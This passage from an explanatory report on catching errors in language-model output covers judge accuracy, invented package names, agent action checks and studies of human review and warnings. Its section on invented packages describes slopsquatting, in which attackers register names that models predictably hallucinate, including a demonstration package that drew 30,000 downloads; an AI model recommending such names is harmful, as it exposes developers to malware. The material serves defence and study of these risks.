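If 200 of the 1,000 answers were wrong, the same check would flag 240 answers, of which 160 (67%) would be wrong. If only 10 were wrong, it would flag 107, of which 8 (7%) would be wrong. So when better retrieval reduces the number of wrong answers, the flags become less reliable, even though the check has not changed. For at least half the flags to be correct in the original example, the check could flag no more than 40 of the right answers, or about 4%.

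Long answers make this hard to achieve. The answers about EU data protection law in the previous section averaged 18 claims. If the judge wrongly flags 1% of supported claims, and its errors are independent, it will flag about 17% of correct answers of that length (1 − 0.99¹⁸). Keeping that figure to 10% requires a false-alarm rate of about 0.6% per claim. Flagging only the doubtful sentence rather than the whole answer helps, as does judging only claims that could do harm.

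Sending a flagged answer back to the model for another try can increase the chance that a wrong answer gets through. If the judge misses 20% of wrong answers, and the model doesn't know the right one and makes up a new answer each time, the chance that one gets through within five tries is 1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%. Lookups avoid this problem because an invented address fails every time. With a judge, it is safer to allow one retry and abstain if that also fails.

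A team also has to measure how accurate its own judge is, and a small test gives only a rough estimate. Catching 40 of 50 wrong answers is consistent with a true catch rate anywhere from about 67% to 89%.

### Invented software packages

Code seems well suited to lookups, because programmers install packages from public registries that list every package name. The largest are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples in the two languages. They collected package names from install commands and from the models' answers about what each task needed, then checked them against the registries' lists. Of 2.23 million recommendations, 19.7% named packages that did not exist. The average was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open ones.

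Spracklen and colleagues reran 500 of the prompts that had produced invented package names, ten times each, and 43% of the invented names came back every time. An attacker can therefore predict which names to register, as in OWASP's scenario. This attack is called slopsquatting.

Researchers tested three defences against invented package names on two open models. RAG added descriptions of real packages to the prompt. In self-checking, the model judged whether its own suggestions were valid and tried again if not. For fine-tuning, the researchers trained the models on earlier responses after removing the invented names.

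| Defence | DeepSeek Coder 6.7B | CodeLlama 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16.1% | 26.3% |
| RAG | 12.2% | 13.4% |
| Self-checking | 13.0% | 25.5% |
| Fine-tuning | 2.7% | 10.3% |
| All three | 2.4% | 9.3% |

Self-checking barely helped CodeLlama because it classified most package names as valid. Fine-tuning worked best but made the code worse: DeepSeek's success rate on a standard set of programming problems fell from 51.4% to 25.3%, and CodeLlama's from 19.6% to 16.4%. For DeepSeek, a registry lookup is a better choice because it removes non-existent names without changing the model.

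The effect of RAG also depends on the programming language. *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* (Djire, Barr and colleagues, 2026) tested RAG on eight small models. It lowered the rate of package hallucination by an average of 10.7 percentage points in Python, 23.4 in Ruby and 24.9 in Rust, but raised it by 12.7 in JavaScript, possibly because of a poor index.

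Frontier open models now invent package names less often, but commercial ones do not. In *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) reused Spracklen's prompts on five newer models, including one open one, and found that 3.6–5.0% of package mentions were invented, compared with 3.59% for the best commercial model in the earlier study. The comparison is loose because Churilov took names only from the responses and did not ask the models for package lists. 104 of the invented names came from all five models, so a malicious package published under one of them could reach users of several providers.

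Both newer studies also show that careless lookups cause false alarms. Python's built-in modules are not on PyPI, and Djire and colleagues found that counting them as invented inflated the rate of invented packages by up to 9.4 points. A package's name can also differ from the name used to import it. Churilov corrected for this and other errors, which lowered every model's rate by about a fifth.

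### When the invented name exists

Checking that a package exists no longer helps once somebody registers the invented name. In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, Willison describes an early demonstration in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package called "huggingface-cli", a name that models kept inventing. It drew 30,000 downloads in three months. In *Names Can Hurt*, Raj and Sahu (2026) combined a registry lookup with a classifier that examined each package's name and registry details. Half of the suggestions their detector flagged were already on PyPI as poor-quality lookalikes of well-known projects, so a lookup alone would have passed them.

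People still rarely register the invented names. Churilov found that they had registered 25 of 2,282 within about six months, at least one of them with malware. But the models also suggested at least 23 names that had hosted malware in the past.

Stronger defences ask whether the team has reason to trust a package:

- An approved list blocks anything that nobody has vetted. Spracklen and colleagues consider this more effective than a registry lookup but blunt, because someone has to keep the list current.
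- Pinning fixes the exact version of each package, ideally with a fingerprint of the file, so that a later malicious release cannot slip in. It does nothing if the first version was malicious.
- Provenance records show which source code and build process produced a package. They expose an impostor that claims to be a known project, but an attacker can supply an accurate record for malicious code.
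- Review of each new dependency should cover its age, maintainers and use, and whether the project needs it at all.

These checks have to run before installation, since installing a package can execute its code.

Code that uses only real packages can still be insecure. Spracklen and colleagues cite earlier research in which 40% of the code from early models contained well-known types of vulnerability, though that figure is too old to apply to current models. Scanners search code for such vulnerabilities, but code can pass a scan because it is broken. When Djire and colleagues ran a scanner, it gave almost no warnings for several methods of steering a model's word choice, but those methods also introduced syntax errors, in up to 29% of programs. A team can test whether a security instruction in the prompt helps by generating the same programs with and without it, then comparing both the scanner's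 findings and the share of programs that pass functional tests.

### Checking an agent's actions

OWASP stresses in its 2026 edition that an agent can turn a wrong answer into a wrong action. Agents can invent tools as well as facts, and *The Reasoning Trap* (2025) found that models with enhanced reasoning invented tools more often than their counterparts in every comparison. Software can reject a call to a tool that doesn't exist, or one with a missing or malformed value, but a well-formed call can still be wrong.

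Suppose an AI support agent asks to refund £480 on an order. Ordinary software should first check the payment database, the authoritative record, to confirm that the order belongs to this customer, that the customer paid at least £480 and that nobody has refunded it already. The software must read these values itself, because taking them from the agent's summary would only compare one of the model's claims with another. It must also read them immediately before issuing the refund, because someone may have issued one since the agent last looked.

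If the record does not match the model's output or the database does not respond, the software should refuse the action. Even a full match doesn't show that the customer wanted a refund rather than a replacement, so irreversible actions above a set value should require a person's approval.

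## Getting people to check the output

OWASP's other four controls are risk communication, interface design, training and human oversight. They all depend on somebody noticing that an answer might be wrong and doing something about it. In *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026) distinguish between being sceptical of an answer, verifying it and relying on it. A customer may doubt a chatbot's answer about refunds and still act on it because the policy is hard to find. Another may look up the policy, misread it and become more confident in the wrong answer.

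Nearly all of the 18 studies in the review measured reliance, but few measured scepticism or checking directly. So when a control fails, it is often unclear whether people never doubted the answer or doubted it but didn't check. General warnings that a system can make mistakes had the weakest and most mixed effects.

A more accurate model does not remove the need to study its users. In one trial that Blanchard and colleagues describe, three models tested without users identified relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models identified them in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used their ordinary resources.

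### Warnings

Kıyak, Coşkun and Budakoğlu (2026), in *'ChatGPT can make mistakes' warnings fail*, gave 186 medical students three short cases, each deliberately ambiguous between two diagnoses. After choosing one, the students saw feedback, presented as ChatGPT's, that argued for the other. They changed their diagnosis 15.9% of the time when the feedback carried a prominent "ChatGPT can make mistakes" notice and 15.3% of the time without it.

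Few students in either group took the advice, so the trial provides little evidence about users who trust a model heavily. It also can't show whether a notice helps people reject bad advice, because both diagnoses were plausible.

Bo, Wan and Anderson had more success with a disclaimer in *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024). About 400 online workers answered two logic questions from the US law school admission test (LSAT) and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered alone, saw advice from GPT-4o and then answered again. One group's advice always ended with a reminder to verify it. A second group saw advice with the model's low-probability words highlighted, and a third got advice that implied an answer without stating it. The table covers the LSAT questions on which a person's first answer differed from the advice.

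| Form of advice | Followed good advice | Followed bad advice |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 66% | 56% |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 44% |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 38% |
| Answer implied, not stated | 58% | 37% |

People who saw the disclaimer followed less of the bad advice but no less of the good advice. The other two designs reduced reliance on bad advice slightly more, but people also appeared to follow less of the good advice.

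The disclaimer may be less effective than it appeared. Its effect was the only statistically significant one among 12 comparisons of appropriate reliance across the two tasks (p = 0.04), and people who saw it did not give significantly more accurate final answers than people who saw plain advice. On the picture task, where people relied on the advice heavily, the disclaimer did not clearly help. Bo and colleagues also caution that people may learn to ignore a notice they see every time.

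Warnings about specific weaknesses look more promising, though there is less evidence on them. Blanchard and colleagues cite an experiment in which telling people where an AI system tended to fail helped them find its errors in three kinds of task. If tests showed that a benefits chatbot often got payment dates wrong, for example, its operator could add a warning to check those dates.

### Explanations, sources and highlighting

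An interface can also give people something to check an answer against. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave 308 people eight difficult factual questions, each with an AI answer that was right half the time. The answers came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

| Shown with the answer | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong |
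|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Without explanations or sources, people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones, because the researchers had picked questions that most people get wrong. Explanations increased acceptance of both. Sources increased acceptance of right answers and reduced acceptance of wrong ones, but with an explanation added, they reduced acceptance of wrong answers much less.

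Whether to show explanations therefore depends on how accurate the system is and how much harm its errors do. If people behaved the same way with a system that was right 95% of the time, showing explanations as well as sources would raise the share of correct final answers from 71% to 77%, but people would still accept more of the system's wrong answers.

People may also be less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation visibly contradicts itself. Three of the 12 wrong explanations happened to do so. One paired the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil with populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with contradictory explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones. With only three contradictory explanations, the difference may partly reflect the questions. Still, software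 could look for contradictions and point them out to users.

Highlighting worked better in an experiment on car shopping than on the LSAT. In *Comparing Traditional and LLM-based Search for Consumer Choice*, Spatharioti, Rothschild and colleagues (2023) first asked 90 people to compare the cargo space and length of pairs of cars. Those using a language model took about half as long as those using a conventional search engine and did equally well on routine comparisons. On a comparison where the model tended to report the wrong cargo measurement, only 47% of its users chose correctly, compared with 93% of search engine users.

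In a second experiment, with 120 people and an older model, the software marked a measurement in red if the model had given it a probability of 50% or less. On the difficult comparison, accuracy was 26% without highlighting, 53% with red highlighting, and 58% when the software also marked more probable measurements in green. Most people who saw highlighting searched again before deciding.

Spatharioti and colleagues had made sure that the model's mistakes on this comparison came with low probabilities. A mistake to which the model assigned a high probability would not have been marked red, and could even have been marked green. The kind of text also matters, because a person can look up a doubtful measurement, whereas an improbable word in a logical argument may be correct.

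### Whether people open citations

Sources help most when people open them, but 189 of the 308 people in Kim and colleagues' experiment never did. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37.0% of the time if they opened a source and 24.2% if they ignored the links. Some of this gap may come from differences between the people, since they chose whether to click. Even people who opened a source gave the wrong answer 63% of the time in these cases, although the sources were mostly accurate.

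Other studies also found little checking. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References in LLM-powered Conversational AI* (2026) found that ChatGPT's references got more attention than any other system's, but people hovered over them only about 22% of the time and clicked them about 12% of the time. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) recorded people checking only 193 of 1,976 answers with citations (9.8%).

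Citations increase trust even when nobody reads them. In a study by Ding and colleagues, people trusted answers with links taken at random from other users' questions less than answers with relevant links, but more than answers with no links. *The Rise of AI Search* (2026) describes a large experiment with a similar result for incorrect and invented links. Since many real citations don't support the claims they accompany, a team should test whether its citations do before displaying them.

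Chatbot answers often contain no link for users to open. In an analysis of real chats, *Signals, Evidence, and Context* (Biswas and Lin, 2026) found that 31.9% of relevant answers invoked an outside authority, such as research or experts, but only 1.33% contained a written-out web address. Users questioned or disputed the answer in 28.7% of their replies. That figure excludes people who never replied, and the logs don't record whether users checked answers elsewhere.

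More detailed evidence can make people sceptical without changing what they do. *PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes an interface that matches each claim in an answer with evidence from scientific papers and shows which claims lack support. The 26 researchers who tested it trusted the model less than when they had ordinary citations, but they relied on its text just as much when editing. They were short of time, and the extra information cluttered the screen.

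### Training

Training in AI did not protect physicians from bad advice in a trial that Qazi and colleagues ran in Pakistan in mid-2025. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians diagnosed six written cases after completing 20 hours of AI training, which covered how to evaluate a model's output critically. All of them could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. About 70% of each group consulted the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician.

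Those physicians scored 73.3% on average for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for physicians who got advice without planted errors. If scores on the three unaltered cases were unaffected, the errors lowered scores on the altered cases by about 23 percentage points. The training did not prevent this loss, but the trial had no untrained group, so it can't show whether the training reduced it.

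People may also fail to learn from experience which advice helped them. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* reports that AI made 65 of 185 medical students more accurate and 26 less accurate. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than students whose accuracy stayed the same did, so a student's rating didn't show whether the AI had helped.

Short lessons can change which questions people plan to ask. In *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically*, Ayre, Taba and colleagues showed Australian adults without a university education either a brief animation or a set of images about asking ChatGPT health questions. On a five-point scale, intention to ask it higher-risk questions averaged 2.42 after the animation and 2.69 after the images, against 3.12 in a group that saw neither. Intentions for lower-risk questions did not change, so the lessons did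 not put people off asking ChatGPT health questions altogether. The trial did not measure what people went on to ask or whether they could spot a wrong answer.

### When professional review fails

Invented cases keep reaching the courts, even though lawyers have a duty to check what they file and a search of a legal database can expose a fake. The researcher Damien Charlotin's public database listed 2,184 court cases involving AI hallucinations, usually fake citations, as of 10 October 2026, according to Vaquill. The total was about 712 in December 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025).

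The database covers any party to a case, so not every entry shows a professional reviewer failing. It also gives no failure rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings lawyers checked properly. But courts in several countries have sanctioned lawyers over AI-assisted filings with false citations, and Blanchard and colleagues note that the courts treated the citations as failures of professional verification, not as excusable errors by the tool.

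Biro and colleagues (2025) measured how well professionals catch errors when they do review. They gave 20 primary care physicians AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages, with errors planted in four of the drafts. For each flawed draft, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to correct the error adequately, according to epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025). The physicians sent 35–45% of the flawed drafts unedited, and 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe.

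Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The suggestions were always right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. When a suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The system was simulated and wasn't a language model, so these figures show how people respond to automated advice, not how often errors occur in practice.

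A company can remain liable for its chatbot's errors even when customers don't check the output. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, concerned a passenger who booked flights after a grandmother's death. The airline's chatbot had suggested that the passenger could apply for a reduced bereavement fare retroactively, which Air Canada did not allow.

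The tribunal rejected Air Canada's argument that its chatbot was a separate entity. It found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate and awarded $650.88 in damages (Thompson, 2024, *Airline ordered to compensate a B.C. man*). The correct policy was elsewhere on the airline's website, but Business Law Today reports that the tribunal did not expect customers to check one part of the site against another. McMillan's *A Word of Caution* notes that the decision does not make clear whether the chatbot used AI. The ruling rests on the airline's duty to give accurate information, whatever technology it used.

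### A procedure for human review

A team should start by deciding which outputs need review. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins et al., 2025) suggests that people may accept output unchecked when a task demands more time or attention than they have. A reviewer who spends five minutes on each draft can check 72 in six hours, so if the system produces 400 a day, one reviewer can't check them all properly.

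Reviewers should prioritize outputs that could injure someone, cost a lot of money or trigger an irreversible action. They should also review answers that the automatic check flags, even though many flags will be false alarms. Checking a small random sample of the rest will show whether these rules miss anything important.

The reviewer should see each claim beside the exact source passage. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that people are more likely to defer to an AI when its output is harder to verify. Given Kim and colleagues' results, it makes sense to hide the model's explanation until the reviewer has decided.

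A source passage is less useful for finding omissions. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) argues that the only way to find what a legal draft has left out is to redo the work. For routine answers, a partial solution that takes less work is a list of points that each kind of answer must cover, such as the exceptions to a refund policy.

For high-stakes decisions, reviewers can record their own judgement before they see the model's. This prevents the model from shaping their first impression and leaves a record of when it changed their minds. But there is little evidence that this order reduces errors. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes a trial by Everett and colleagues in which AI improved diagnosis whether it gave the first opinion or the second. In Bo and colleagues' experiment, everyone answered before seeing the model's advice, but people who saw plain advice followed 56% of the bad advice.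 Judging first also uses much of the time the AI saves, so it makes little sense for routine messages.

Finally, the team should plant errors in some drafts, as the first section described, and measure how many the reviewers catch. These should include omissions as well as false statements. Reviewers should know that the team plants errors, but not which drafts contain them. Planted errors should also be fairly rare, since reviewers may check more carefully than usual if every third draft is wrong. Software must hold back the altered drafts so that none reaches a customer.

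A team that plants errors in a model's output can show reviewers after each round which ones they missed. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) found that people adjusted their reliance to a model's accuracy within a few rounds when they learned the right answer each time. Such feedback is rare in ordinary work, but the team can give it here because it already knows the answers.

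If reviewers catch 70 of 100 planted errors, their true catch rate is probably between 60% and 78%. If they catch only about 30%, as the physicians in Biro's study did, the team should not rely on review to make high-stakes outputs safe. Until the rate improves, the team should stop using the system for those outputs or have people write them from scratch.
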